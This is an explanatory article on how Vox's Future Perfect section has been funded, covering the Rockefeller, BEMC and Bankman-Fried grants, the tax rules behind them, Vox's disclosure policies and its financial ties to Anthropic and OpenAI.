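# Funding and editorial independence of Vox's Future Perfect

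## What Future Perfect is and who has paid for it

Vox is an American news website that began publishing in 2014. It specialises in articles, podcasts and videos that explain the background to the news. It is a commercial business, part of Vox Media, and advertising has long been a major source of its income.

Future Perfect is a section of Vox, launched on 15 October 2018, that covers problems its founders thought the press neglected, including extreme poverty, pandemics, the treatment of farm animals and the risks of advanced AI. Its journalists took their sense of what matters from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, and whose main causes include global health, animal welfare and risks from AI. Dylan Matthews, the Vox correspondent who led the section with the policy editor Elbert Ventura, explained the idea in Nieman Lab's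 *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) with the example of J. Paul Getty, who spent a fortune on art without first asking where the money could do the most good. Kelsey Piper, one of the first staff writers, announced the section to the movement in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect*, and worried that effective altruism's ideas might get watered down as they reached a wider public.

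The section is also funded differently from most of a commercial news site. Vox states on its writers' pages that foundations and individual donors support Future Perfect in part. Some of those donors support causes that the section reports on. Whether that affects the journalism depends partly on how much they gave and on what terms, and only some of that is public.

### The grants

Vox acknowledged its donors on a page called *Support Future Perfect*, first published on 29 October 2021. *Future Perfect*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists four major donors since 2018: the Rockefeller Foundation, James McClave, Animal Charity Evaluators and the BEMC Foundation. It dates BEMC's support to 2021–2023, while a later, undated copy of the Vox page gives "2021-Present". The family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange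 FTX, also awarded Future Perfect a grant.

The wiki entry has names and years but no sums. Press reports and tax returns fill in part of the picture:

| Funder | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 | $380,000 | Launching the section |
| James McClave | 2020 | Not public | Not public |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 2020–2021 | Not public | Included sponsorship of a podcast |
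| BEMC Foundation | July 2021 | $611,527 | Operations |
| BEMC Foundation | 2022 | $1,834,581 (recipient inferred) | Probably operations |
| BEMC Foundation | June 2023 | $611,527 | Operations |
| BEMC Foundation | 2024 | $2,418,054 | Coverage of AI safety, public health, animal welfare and other subjects |

Vox received the Rockefeller grant before the section existed. In *Future Perfect*, a talk on the first year of coverage, Piper recalled hearing about the grant at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was telling people that Vox had just received it. The grant ran for 14 months, averaging about $27,000 a month. Nieman Lab named six people on the launch team, including a podcast producer and an engagement manager, and described a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast. Vox probably paid for some of this itself.

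Rockefeller's spokesperson, Matt Herrick, said that people and organisations with new wealth were making "big bets" on lifting others out of poverty, and that Vox would explore the social impact of those efforts. This stated reason for the funding had little to do with effective altruism itself. Rockefeller was paying for journalism about whether large donors do any good, which is respectable but also awkward, since it is a large donor itself.

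Far less is known about the next two funders. McClave gave in 2020 as a private individual, and private individuals do not publish their gifts. Animal Charity Evaluators, which researches and recommends animal charities, supported the section in 2020 and 2021 and sponsored a podcast. Siviq's *Vox Media LLC*, a page on a site that republishes US tax data, lists a $130,686 payment to Vox Media for "Media" in the charity's return for tax year 2022. This payment may have been for Future Perfect.

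There is little evidence that this payment was for the podcast. The year is wrong, the entry does not mention Future Perfect, and the payment is listed among fees to contractors, so it could just as well be for advertising. The absence of an earlier entry does not prove much either, because charities have to name only their five highest-paid contractors above $100,000, and a smaller sponsorship would not be listed.

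### What BEMC's tax returns show

BEMC is a private foundation, a type of US charity usually funded by one person, family or company. Private foundations must file a public return each year, Form 990-PF, that lists their grants' recipients and amounts. BEMC is therefore by far the best documented of Future Perfect's funders, and it is also the largest on record.

James McClave is the foundation's president and treasurer. Its amended return for 2021, which Siviq reproduces, also lists him as the only contributor, with gifts worth $18.4 million that year. The gifts were a $2 million promissory note due from Jane Street, a New York trading firm, and a right, worth $16.4 million, to capital in a partnership called JSHP. Two of the four names on the donor list are therefore connected to McClave, who has reportedly also invested in the AI company Anthropic. He appears to have given personally in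 2020 and through the foundation from 2021 onwards.

BEMC paid Future Perfect $611,527 on 12 July 2021 to "fund operations". The return that lists this payment also lists a further $2,446,108 approved for later payment to the section. That is exactly four times the first payment, so the full commitment of $3,057,635 looks like five equal instalments.

The later returns are consistent with this. Grantable's *Bemc Foundation* (2026), a profile built from the same filings, shows a single grant of $1,834,581 in 2022 without naming the recipient. That is exactly three instalments, so the grant almost certainly went to Future Perfect. The fifth instalment followed on 1 June 2023, according to that year's return on Siviq, after which BEMC had no approved future grants outstanding. The end of the original commitment would also explain why the EA Forum's entry lists BEMC's support as ending in 2023.

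BEMC renewed its funding in 2024, giving the section $2,418,054, about four times the old instalment. Counting the 2022 grant, BEMC's total for 2021 to 2024 is roughly $5.48 million, more than fourteen times what Rockefeller put in to start the section. The foundation could afford this, as it had cashed in part of its JSHP stake at the end of 2023 for $6.75 million, slightly more than the $6.4 million it gave away the following year.

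Vox may spend these restricted grants only on a named project. Within Future Perfect, the early ones look broad, because "operations" covers salaries and almost anything else. The money paid for fellows and additional staff. The section began a series on preparing for pandemics in April 2022, and by that August the team had nine people, according to the EA Forum's entry.

The purpose field in the 2024 return is worded differently. It describes a programme that "expanded coverage on ai safety", followed by public health, animal welfare, economic development and policymaking. BEMC therefore told the tax authorities that its money had supported AI safety coverage. The past tense reads more like a recipient's year-end account of its work than a funder's order for stories about AI, but the wording doesn't establish who chose the subjects.

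According to the returns, Vox reported to BEMC on 12 July 2022, a year after the first payment, that it had spent $183,215 of that money, less than a third. By 29 March 2024 it had spent $357,774 of the June 2023 instalment. If those reports are complete, the section received money well before it needed it. A newsroom that already has a year's funding has less reason to fear annoying a donor, although the donor still decides whether to renew.

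BEMC's only other recorded grantee is GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism. GiveWell received $1 million in 2023 and $4 million in 2024. Future Perfect received slightly over half of the money BEMC gave away in its first four years of grantmaking. The foundation states on its tax return that it gives only to organisations it has already selected, so it does not take applications.

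### How a foundation can pay a for-profit publisher

US tax law allows a charitable foundation to give millions of dollars to a commercial news company as long as the money serves a charitable purpose, and educating the public counts as one. The foundation must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means it must look into the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement on how the recipient may use the money, collect reports on the spending and pass the details on to the Internal Revenue Service. A recipient that is not a charity must also keep the grant in a separate fund. A foundation that skips these steps owes a penalty tax on the grant.

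BEMC's returns follow this pattern. They list GiveWell as a public charity and Future Perfect as a non-charity, and they state that the foundation exercised expenditure responsibility. That lets the payments to Future Perfect count, like any other grant, towards the minimum the foundation must distribute each year, roughly 5% of its investment assets. The recipient is named as "Vox Media Future Perfect Project", at Vox Media's address in Washington, as one would expect if the company holds the money in a separate fund.

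One side effect is that the law requires BEMC to monitor how Vox spends the money, and Vox has to report its spending to BEMC. This matters for editorial independence, the principle that journalists and their editors alone decide what to cover and what to say. The reports can be limited to budgets and general descriptions, and the rules don't require a donor to see a story before publication.

### Money from readers

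Vox first asked its readers for contributions during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Trusting News' *Vox explains audience support program*, the site offered no subscriptions at the time and wanted to keep all its work free. Vox added a monthly membership programme around its tenth anniversary, in 2024, and announced it by email to past contributors. Readers could still make one-time contributions of any size without joining.

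In November 2025 the programme expanded to Patreon, a platform where audiences pay writers and producers directly. Members there get exclusive video series, monthly livestreams with Vox journalists and community chats. Vox gave its existing members a year of access at no extra cost. The same announcement listed unlimited access to Vox.com as a membership benefit, so the 2020 promise to keep everything free had evidently lapsed by then.

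None of this money is a charitable donation, even if the appeals make it sound like one. US law allows tax deductions only for gifts to qualifying organisations, mostly charities, and Vox is a business. A reader who sends Vox $50 therefore can't deduct it, but a wealthy donor can generally deduct a gift to a private foundation, within limits, and the foundation can then pass the money to the same newsroom.

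The general appeals do not reserve any money for Future Perfect either. Vox said that contributions support its journalism across the website, YouTube and podcasts, and gave Future Perfect as one example of what they might help pay for. The Patreon announcement promoted podcasts such as *Today, Explained* and *Unexplainable*. Readers' money may well reach the section through Vox's general budget, but there is no public figure for how much.

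### Grants to Vox as a whole

Other nonprofit money goes to Vox or its parent company and should not be counted as Future Perfect funding, even where the subject overlaps. The clearest case is in Outrider Foundation's *Joshua Keating Named Outrider AI & Nuclear Weapons Fellow at Vox* (2025). In August 2025 Outrider, which supports journalism on nuclear threats and climate change, announced a fellowship for Keating, a Vox journalist, to report on how AI and nuclear weapons affect each other. Its partner in the fellowship was Journalism Funding Partners, a nonprofit that channels charitable money to newsrooms. The topic would suit Future Perfect, but Outrider described the post as a fellowship at Vox, did not mention the section and gave no amount.

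Payments to the parent company, Vox Media, are even harder to interpret. The Siviq list that includes Animal Charity Evaluators also includes $800,000 from the Resources Legacy Fund, an environmental nonprofit, for "consulting" in 2022 and 2023, and $400,000 from Travel Portland for a campaign tied to the television show *Top Chef*. The Travel Portland payment was plainly for marketing. The total of all nonprofit payments to Vox Media therefore overstates philanthropic support for Vox's journalism, and overstates support for Future Perfect even more.

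### The new owner and the section's future

On 8 July 2026 Lupa Systems (2026), James Murdoch's media and technology holding company, announced that it had completed its purchase of Vox, *New York Magazine* and the Vox Media Podcast Network. The three now form a Lupa subsidiary that keeps the Vox Media name and its longtime chief executive, Jim Bankoff. After the sale, Vox (2026) still told readers in guidelines current on 29 July that it accepted membership money and funding from philanthropic organisations and individuals.

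A reorganisation followed within weeks. Katz (2026) reported in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* that Vox laid off four people on 20 August and that its editor-in-chief, Swati Sharma, told staff the site would focus on five areas: changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. A source told Katz that the layoffs were unrelated to the sale.

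Some of Future Perfect's old subjects fit the five areas Vox will cover better than others. Animal welfare could go under the natural world, and AI under changes in society or shifting power. Poverty in distant countries, the cause effective altruism began with, doesn't clearly fit any of them. But the five areas don't show whether Future Perfect will continue as a section with its own staff and budget, because a named section can run stories from several areas.

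Its present funding is uncertain too. BEMC is the most recent major donor on record, but its latest return on Grantable, as of September 2026, covers 2024. That year's grant was large enough to last well beyond December 2024, and BEMC may have given more since. If Vox closed the section, it could not simply move what was left of BEMC's money to its other coverage, because the tax rules require an expenditure responsibility agreement to commit the recipient to repaying any money it does not use for the grant's purpose.

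## How Vox separates funders from editors and tells readers about them

Vox publishes its rules on funders in its site-wide ethics guidelines and in a shorter ethics statement on the author pages of Future Perfect's writers. As of June 2026, Vox had last changed the guidelines on 20 November 2025. The same rules were still posted in late July, three weeks after the sale to Lupa.

### The stated rules

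Vox says in the guidelines that its revenue comes from advertising, membership and philanthropic grants, and that none of these interferes with its editorial teams or influences their content. It adds that money from foundations and individuals does not affect its editorial independence. On Dylan Matthews's author page, Vox says that Future Perfect makes all editorial decisions separately from fundraising and commercial considerations.

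Journalists call this kind of arrangement a firewall, a rule or division of staff that keeps fundraisers and funders out of editorial decisions. Vox has the rule but doesn't promise the division of staff, so an editor could help write a grant proposal and also assign stories without breaking it. That wouldn't be unusual for a small grant-funded team, since foundations like to hear from the people who will do the work. But the separation then depends on the judgment of someone who knows who is paying, as Matthews did when Rockefeller funded the launch.

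When Vox promises that grants don't influence content, it probably means that donors don't pick the stories, read drafts or have a say in the conclusions. Vox can realistically promise that much, but the promise as worded can't be literally true. If BEMC's 2024 grant let Vox run more articles on AI safety, as the foundation's tax return suggests, the grant influenced its content.

Vox's guidelines are much more specific about advertisers than about grants. Under the label "Presented by", a sponsor may choose which content to support but has no control over it. Under "Paid Content For", an advertiser may help with general topics or themes but can't approve the result. Vox's commercial staff develop the third kind, ordinary advertising, with the advertiser and without the newsroom. The guidelines don't make these distinctions for grants, so a reader can't tell whether a foundation that pays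 for coverage of a subject has only chosen what to support or has also helped set the themes.

Vox's most concrete promise is about removing articles. It says that it does so only in rare cases, that funders never direct or influence a removal, and that editorial leadership approves every one. Outsiders have some chance of catching a breach, because a deleted article usually leaves links and archived copies behind. But the promise is fairly undemanding, because a donor's influence would more likely affect which stories editors assign. People outside the newsroom can't see which stories were never commissioned.

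Future Perfect's writers may cover organisations they have donated to, and Vox promises to disclose such donations clearly when they are relevant. The site-wide guidelines seem stricter because they require staff to refrain from donating to causes that could compromise their coverage. The two rules are consistent only if donating to a malaria charity, for example, doesn't compromise a writer's coverage of malaria charities. That position is defensible for a section with roots in a movement about giving, but another newsroom might judge differently.

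### Changes since 2024

Vox's rules on grants used to be less detailed. In a July 2024 copy of its guidelines, Vox said only that some of Vox Media's publications took money from their audiences and from grant organisations, and that this did not affect their independence. The clause on removals ruled out influence by advertisers but didn't mention funders, and the guidelines had no specific rule about disclosing a grant in a story. By then, Future Perfect was almost six years old, and BEMC had been funding part of it for three years.

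The current guidelines are better on all of these points, but Vox also dropped two useful things. The older guidelines said that a journalist with a conflict of interest would step aside from the story, disclose the conflict, or both, when editorially appropriate. The current ones mention only disclosure. They also link to a page on how Vox makes money instead of a list of Vox Media's investors. Dropping the wording on stepping aside may not matter much in practice, because Vox also follows separate guidelines from its parent company, which may still require it.

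### What the disclosure rule covers

Under the new rule, Vox promises a disclosure when it writes about "a company with which Vox has a current grant funding or investment relationship". Almost every important word in that phrase excludes some cases.

The sensible reading is that an article about BEMC itself would need a disclosure. A foundation is not a company in the everyday sense, but foundations give newsrooms most of their grants, so the words "grant funding" would apply to very little if "company" excluded foundations. Disclosure is least useful in this case, since journalists have little reason to write about BEMC.

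The word "current" limits disclosure more firmly. Rockefeller's grant ended in 2019, so Vox could now write about the Rockefeller Foundation without mentioning that it paid to launch Future Perfect. The same applies to Animal Charity Evaluators and the Bankman-Fried foundation. Some cut-off is reasonable, because readers learn very little from knowing about a small grant made long ago. But a newsroom may hope for more money from a past donor and sometimes gets it, as Vox did when BEMC renewed its funding. Ending disclosure a few years after the last payment would address this better.

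The largest gap in the disclosure rule is that it does not cover what donors own. If a donor to Future Perfect holds shares in an AI company, that does not give Vox a grant or investment relationship with the company, so the rule as written does not apply. The same gap exists for Vox's new owner, Lupa. An article about Lupa would clearly need a disclosure, but an article about a company in which Lupa has a stake might not.

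The disclosure rule doesn't require Vox to mention BEMC in an article about GiveWell, because BEMC funds both organizations but GiveWell doesn't fund Vox. It also doesn't require a disclosure in an article arguing that governments should take AI risk more seriously, even though BEMC has paid Future Perfect to cover that subject. Attaching a note to every article on a subject that some donor cares about would be impractical, so a standing page that names the donors and what they fund is a better tool.

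Vox does make a general promise to disclose conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate", and gives as examples a personal or family relationship, a personal financial investment and relevant political activity. These examples are mostly about individual journalists, but the list is open-ended, so an editor could choose whether to apply it to a donor's shareholdings.

### What readers can check

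Vox has published the names of Future Perfect's major donors and the years they gave. The amounts are public for only some of them. The grant agreements are not public, so readers have to take Vox's word that they contain no editorial conditions.

Even the list of names may be incomplete. Vox says in its ethics statement that "individual donors" support the section, but McClave is the only individual among the major donors on the EA Forum's list. The plural may be loose wording, or other people may have given smaller sums.

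The guidelines also don't make clear who would act if someone broke the rules. They give editorial leadership the final say on removals and provide an email address for corrections, but they don't mention an ombudsman or anyone else outside the chain of command. Vox says it prefers that staff discuss concrete situations with colleagues and supervisors rather than rely on a rulebook that tries to cover every dilemma. This is a sensible way to run a newsroom, but it gives readers few specific commitments to hold Vox to.

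The Institute for Nonprofit News, a membership body for nonprofit newsrooms in North America, has a standard useful for comparison, which Proof News reproduces on its *Donors* page. A newsroom that adopts it keeps full authority over its content and maintains a firewall between news decisions and all sources of revenue. It may take money for coverage of particular topics if it keeps editorial control. It gives donors no right to review or influence content, and it names everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year.

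The standard doesn't apply to Vox, which is a commercial publisher, though much of what Vox promises is similar. Unlike the standard, Vox's guidelines set no threshold above which it must name a donor, and they don't specifically bar donors from reading articles before publication. The closest they come is a general promise that grants have no influence. The Institute is also more candid in openly allowing donors to pay for coverage of a topic.

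However, the standard, as Proof News reproduces it, doesn't call for newsrooms to publish the size of each gift or the grant agreement. A reader of a nonprofit site could therefore know as little about a grant's terms as a reader of Future Perfect. But the nonprofit, unlike Vox Media, must file a public tax return showing its total contributions.

### The ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

AI coverage is where these rules matter most, because Vox has a financial tie to each of two rival AI companies.

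Future Perfect is linked to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, through McClave's foundation, BEMC. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), a feature by Matthews, says that McClave invested in Anthropic and that his foundation partly funds Future Perfect. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists him in the company's first two funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million. The second was in April 2022, nine months after BEMC's first payment to Future Perfect, so McClave was backing both Anthropic and the Vox section that covers it at about the same time.

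McClave seems unlikely to profit much from this, since one friendly article would barely change the value of a stake in Anthropic. The more plausible worry is that an editor might hesitate to run a harsh article about a company that the section's largest known donor has invested in. A ban on editorial input from donors wouldn't prevent that, because an editor could hesitate without hearing from anyone.

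OpenAI has a commercial agreement with all of Vox Media. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), dated 29 May, says that ChatGPT's answers would draw on material from Vox, *The Verge*, *New York Magazine* and other titles, credit the publication and refer readers to its site. The companies also planned to develop products for Vox Media's audience and advertisers. According to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024), the agreement runs for several years and licenses Vox Media's archive to OpenAI for training its models.

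The New York Magazine Union's *STATEMENT* on the OpenAI deal says that employees of the magazine, a sister publication of Vox, had not heard the deal was under consideration until the company told them about it. If the same was true at Vox, it is weak evidence that the business side didn't promise OpenAI anything about coverage, because the people writing the coverage weren't consulted. It also means that reporters can acquire a conflict of interest without warning, through a deal they had no say in.

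Vox has disclosed its ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither clearly falls under its disclosure rule. Anthropic has not given Vox a grant, and a licensing agreement with OpenAI is neither a grant nor, on an ordinary reading, an investment.

### Disclosures in four articles

Four articles on these companies give some idea of how Vox does this. The first is Matthews's 2023 feature. The second, Future Perfect's *Claude has an 80-page “soul document”* (2026), is Sigal Samuel's interview with Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who wrote most of the document describing Claude's intended character.

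The other two, both published by Vox, date from early March 2026, after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and reached an agreement with OpenAI. In *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026), Eric Levitz compared the companies' beliefs. Samuel asked how the episode affected the case for racing China to build AI.

| Article | Date | Discloses the Anthropic tie? | Discloses the OpenAI agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
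| Matthews on Anthropic | July 2023, updated that autumn | Yes, naming McClave | The agreement did not exist yet |
| Samuel's interview with Askell | 28 January 2026 | Yes, without naming him | Not in the introduction |
| Levitz on Anthropic and OpenAI | 4 March 2026 | Yes, without naming him | Yes |
| Samuel on the Pentagon dispute | Early March 2026 | Yes, without naming him | Yes |

This is a good record, though four articles are far too few to show how often Vox leaves a disclosure out. All four disclose the Anthropic tie, and both of the March articles, which deal directly with OpenAI, disclose Vox's agreement with it. The introduction to the Askell interview mentions only BEMC, but that is the tie that matters most there because the interview is about Anthropic's chatbot. Levitz appears to have been writing outside Future Perfect, which suggests that Vox also discloses the section's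 donor elsewhere on the site. The 2026 disclosures have almost the same wording, so Vox probably has a standard text, which makes writers less likely to forget the disclosure.

The disclosures have become more prominent but less informative. Matthews's 2023 disclosure named McClave and mentioned the Bankman-Fried grant, but it came well into a long feature, in a passage about Anthropic's investors. In January 2026 Samuel put hers in the second paragraph, where far more readers will see it. It refers to the BEMC Foundation, "whose major funder was also an early investor in Anthropic", and adds that "they don't have any editorial input into our content", but readers have to look up the foundation to find out who the funder is.

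None of the four includes how much BEMC has given, how large McClave's stake was or whether he still has it. The last omission matters most. The phrase "was also an early investor" could describe someone who sold years ago and has no financial interest in how the company does today, or someone who kept the shares and may have a very large one.

The OpenAI disclosure is also vaguer than necessary. In both March articles, Vox describes its parent as one of several publishers that have "partnership agreements" with OpenAI and says its reporting remains independent. The disclosure doesn't mention that OpenAI licenses Vox Media's archive for training. "Vox Media licenses its journalism to OpenAI" would be shorter and clearer.

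Some ties aren't financial. Matthews wrote in his feature that when he walked into Anthropic's offices, he recognised several employees, including Askell, from effective altruism conferences he had attended as a Future Perfect writer. The current disclosure rule did not exist then and wouldn't require him to mention this. But readers arguably learn more about the section's closeness to the company from this than from McClave's investment.

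The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who host a podcast that mocks AI hype, were unimpressed by Samuel's disclosure. In *LIVE*, Hanna and Bender (2026) read out the line about editorial input, and Hanna answered it with a dry "Sure." But they mainly criticized the journalism. Samuel had asked Claude what it wanted to know from Askell and then printed its reaction to her answer, which Bender took as a sign that Samuel had no distance from Anthropic. That criticism would apply equally if McClave had never invested in the company.

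## The Bankman-Fried grant and what Vox did with it

In early August 2022, Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe, awarded Future Perfect a restricted grant of $200,000 for a reporting project in 2023. Vox described the project's subject as "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress" in a note on the grant, which The Post Millennial quoted in *FTX crypto bro showered media orgs Vox, ProPublica, Intercept, Semafor and more*.

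The grant was modest for the section, about a third of one early instalment from BEMC. But Bankman-Fried was a much more awkward donor than McClave. He was one of the largest funders of effective altruism and increasingly influential in US politics, so Future Perfect could hardly avoid writing about him.

### Coverage before the collapse

Matthews published a long feature on effective altruism's new wealth on 8 August 2022, within days of the award. In the copy on REDEF, a site that curates journalism, the disclosure follows, in brackets, a sentence about Bankman-Fried's $12.8 billion fortune and his plan to give almost all of it away. Readers learned that his "philanthropic arm" had given Future Perfect a project grant, but not its amount or purpose. The disclosure was still decent, because it was prompt and placed where it was relevant, and Vox's guidelines had no specific rule on disclosing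 grants even two years later.

The feature was friendly to Bankman-Fried in places. Matthews repeated the familiar picture of a vegan billionaire who ate frozen burgers, drove a Corolla and slept on a bean bag. He was more critical of Bankman-Fried's political activity. Bankman-Fried had spent $10 million on a failed attempt to get Carrick Flynn, a longtime effective altruist, elected to Congress from Oregon, while also lobbying Congress on cryptocurrency regulation. Matthews called this a "big optical blunder" that threatened to make the whole movement look like a cover for crypto interests.

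That criticism was about appearances, though. Matthews didn't try to establish whether the suspicion was correct, and the feature doesn't cover how FTX handled its customers' money or how separate it was from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Matthews worried that the movement depended too heavily on a few mega-donors, but the financial danger he described was a fall in the markets.

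Matthews was harsher elsewhere. In an article after the collapse, he quoted himself from that August calling it "actually morally questionable" for FTX to buy Super Bowl and *Vogue* advertising that encouraged ordinary people to put money into crypto. This is the best evidence in the episode that the grant didn't buy silence, because he was attacking a new donor's core business while the donor was still rich.

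Vox added two clarifications to the feature within a week, one about Bankman-Fried's motives for giving to candidates in 2024 and the other about his involvement with a political fundraising group. It isn't public who asked for them, and people who appear in articles often ask for changes like this.

The timing makes the grant's effect hard to judge. Matthews must have done most of his reporting before the award, and Piper had interviewed Bankman-Fried for a profile in May. But grants take time to arrange, so Future Perfect may well have been seeking the money while covering Bankman-Fried. Vox's present disclosure rule would not cover that period, since it applies only to current grants.

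Coverage probably wouldn't have been much tougher without the money, either. Soon after the collapse, the libertarian magazine *Reason* found it striking how gingerly *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were treating Bankman-Fried, although neither had taken his money. Even without the grant, Matthews would have had a reason to go easy on Bankman-Fried, who he believed would put billions into excellent causes.

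### Piper's interview

*FTX's implosion and SBF's arrest, explained*, a December 2022 Vox article by Stewart, dates the start of FTX's collapse to 2 November, when information about Alameda's finances leaked. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, which FTX didn't have, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its new chief executive later told Congress that Alameda had traded with customers' funds.

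Piper messaged Bankman-Fried on Twitter on 13 November. She wrote in Vox's *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself* that she hadn't expected an answer, because people under investigation by two federal agencies don't usually talk to reporters. He answered at length, telling her that regulators "make everything worse", and he seemed to agree that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. Piper wrote that much of what he said appalled her.

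Some readers took the remark about ethics as an admission that Bankman-Fried had never believed in effective altruism. Others disagreed in *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a discussion on the EA Forum. They pointed out that Piper had been asking about moral limits on the pursuit of good outcomes, so he may only have meant that he never accepted those limits.

Bankman-Fried then complained on Twitter that he had been talking to a friend and hadn't intended the messages to be public. According to a commenter in the forum discussion, Piper disputed on Twitter that they were friends and said she could find no earlier contact between them except the May interview. In a forum comment, Piper wrote that she had explained at the start of that interview how on-the-record conversations work. Before publishing, she had also emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about what he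 had told her, and he had replied without objecting.

Several commenters were unconvinced. They thought her casual tone and emoji reactions made the chat seem private, and that she should have asked him explicitly whether she could publish it. Piper conceded that she would have reminded most people that they might appear in print, and that she had been less careful with him. She wrote, "It is not my job to protect EA," and said that with $10 billion missing, she felt a stronger duty to get answers.

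It would be hard to call the interview deference to a donor, but it is weak evidence that Future Perfect was independent of Bankman-Fried while he was rich. By mid-November he had no more money to give, Vox had good reason to distance itself from him, and much of the financial press wanted the same interview. An editor who had spent the summer blocking critical stories about him would have run it just as gladly as one who had never thought about the grant. There is no sign that anyone at Vox did block such stories.

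The interview is better evidence of independence from effective altruism, which still had plenty of money and influence after FTX failed. Piper was involved in the movement herself, and the interview she published embarrassed it badly.

### Matthews's account of the grant

Matthews took longer to respond. He was too angry and depressed to write much for weeks, which made his editor impatient. He published his article on 12 December, the day the Bahamian authorities arrested Bankman-Fried.

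*How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (Vox, 2022) gave the amount of the grant and said that under its terms Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence, as was standard for all the section's grants. Dylan Matthews, who wrote the article, also said that he was an effective altruist, but that his editor and most of the section's staff were not.

With hindsight, Matthews wished the section had not taken the money. He called the result "the worst of both worlds", because the grant hadn't helped the reporting and had put Vox's reputation at risk. But he didn't regret the decision given what Vox knew at the time. US newsrooms had lost 26% of their jobs between 2008 and 2020, Vox needed revenue, and there was little reason to think the money was ill-gotten. He had long thought crypto as a whole was a kind of scam, but a foolish business can still be legal.

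At least one organisation had been more cautious. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund, another of Bankman-Fried's charitable ventures, had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research site on global problems. That was more than 37 times what Vox accepted. The site's founder, Max Roser, said its trustees turned the money down after due diligence and other checks. He didn't say what the checks had found, so this doesn't prove that Vox could have spotted a fraud.

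Matthews also wrote in the article that he had never met Bankman-Fried or spoken to him one on one, but that a couple of times people from Bankman-Fried's charitable or political networks had pitched him ideas and copied Bankman-Fried in. Matthews told this story to show how unprofessional the operation was, but it also bears on editorial independence, because it shows that a donor's associates could pitch directly to the journalist who had led the section. Publicists pitch reporters constantly, and nothing suggests that Matthews used these ideas or that they arrived after the grant. Still, a firewall that only keeps donors out of editorial decisions doesn't stop their associates from pitching ideas with the donor copied in.

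Matthews also said the Bankman-Fried foundations' money was for "coverage and political action around improving the long-term trajectory of humanity". He meant this as a defence, since he thought the subject was worthwhile, but it suggests that the donor saw journalism and politics as two ways to pursue the same goals. A newsroom can take such a donor's money and stay independent, as long as its editors remember that he wants something from the coverage.

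### What happened to the money

On 12 December, Vox was still deciding what to do with the grant. Matthews wrote that it was "more complicated than just giving it back", partly because nobody could be sure the money would reach FTX's victims. A week later, a Vox spokesperson said that the section had spent $14,000, or 7% of the grant, before news of the bankruptcy and suspected fraud. The project remained on hold. Future Perfect intended to hand over the remaining $186,000 "if and when a restitution fund is created".

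Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got From Disgraced FTX* made this sound more definite than it was by omitting the condition from its headline. It also misquoted the spokesperson as saying the $14,000 was "suspended" instead of "expended", which reverses the meaning.

There is no known public report that Vox ever paid the $186,000. It may have done so, since news outlets could easily have missed such a small repayment in FTX's bankruptcy filings. But Vox made the promise publicly, and it could have confirmed whether it had paid with one sentence on its page about the section's donors.

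AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* (January 2023) reports that FTX's new management was already asking for donations back but was struggling to tally gifts made through many different entities.

ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, shows how a recipient could deal with the problem. In February 2022, ProPublica (2022) announced a three-year, $5 million grant from the same foundation for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. From the start, readers could also see which jobs the grant would pay for. The foundation had paid $1.6 million by the time FTX failed. On 20 December, the day after Vox's statement, ProPublica said that it would return all of that money and had ended its relationship with the foundation.

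ProPublica then took eleven months to work out the details. In November 2023, it told readers it had reached an agreement to return the money to the FTX debtors, the group of bankrupt companies responsible for repaying customers. It had waited until it was clear which entities should receive the money. Matthews was right that giving the money back was complicated, but ProPublica's agreement showed that it was possible.

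ProPublica's promise covered everything the foundation had paid, while Vox offered only what it hadn't spent. A commenter on *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an EA Forum post about what to do with $6,000 left over from an FTX grant, argued that repaying money already spent is less of a hardship for a charity than for a worker or business that gave fair value in return. Vox Media is a business, but it had used Bankman-Fried's money for its own journalism, as a charity would, and hadn't sold him anything. Also, $14,000 is not much for a company of its size.

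ProPublica said it would continue its pandemic reporting with other resources, while Vox left its innovation project on hold. Vox had barely started the project, so stopping interrupted less work.

### Defector's criticism

In the week of Bankman-Fried's arrest, the staff-owned sports and culture site Defector published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*, which called Matthews's article "an arrogant defense of EA and its priors". That description is only partly fair. Matthews did argue that neither billionaires' money nor effective altruism's focus on the far future was the real problem, and he compared refusing money from rich donors to unilateral disarmament. But he also called the movement "deeply immature and myopic" and blamed its culture for some of what Bankman-Fried did.

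Defector's broader argument was that Bankman-Fried's grants and investments helped entrench a system in which news organisations see rich benefactors as their best hope of survival. It rejected the idea that he had bought newsrooms' loyalty or influenced their coverage of him. It wanted people to examine how such money shapes what newsrooms cover and what happens when the money goes away, and it favoured public funding and democratically controlled newsrooms over patronage.

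Future Perfect's innovation project fits this argument well. The subject got reporting time because a donor paid for it, and the work stopped when the donor went bust. Donors can affect what gets covered in this way without anyone changing a word of an article. Matthews would probably answer that the project might not have existed without donors, and Defector said it was hard to blame newsrooms for taking money where they could get it. But Matthews accepted rich donors as the best of some bad options, whereas Defector argued that relying on them makes better options less likely to emerge.

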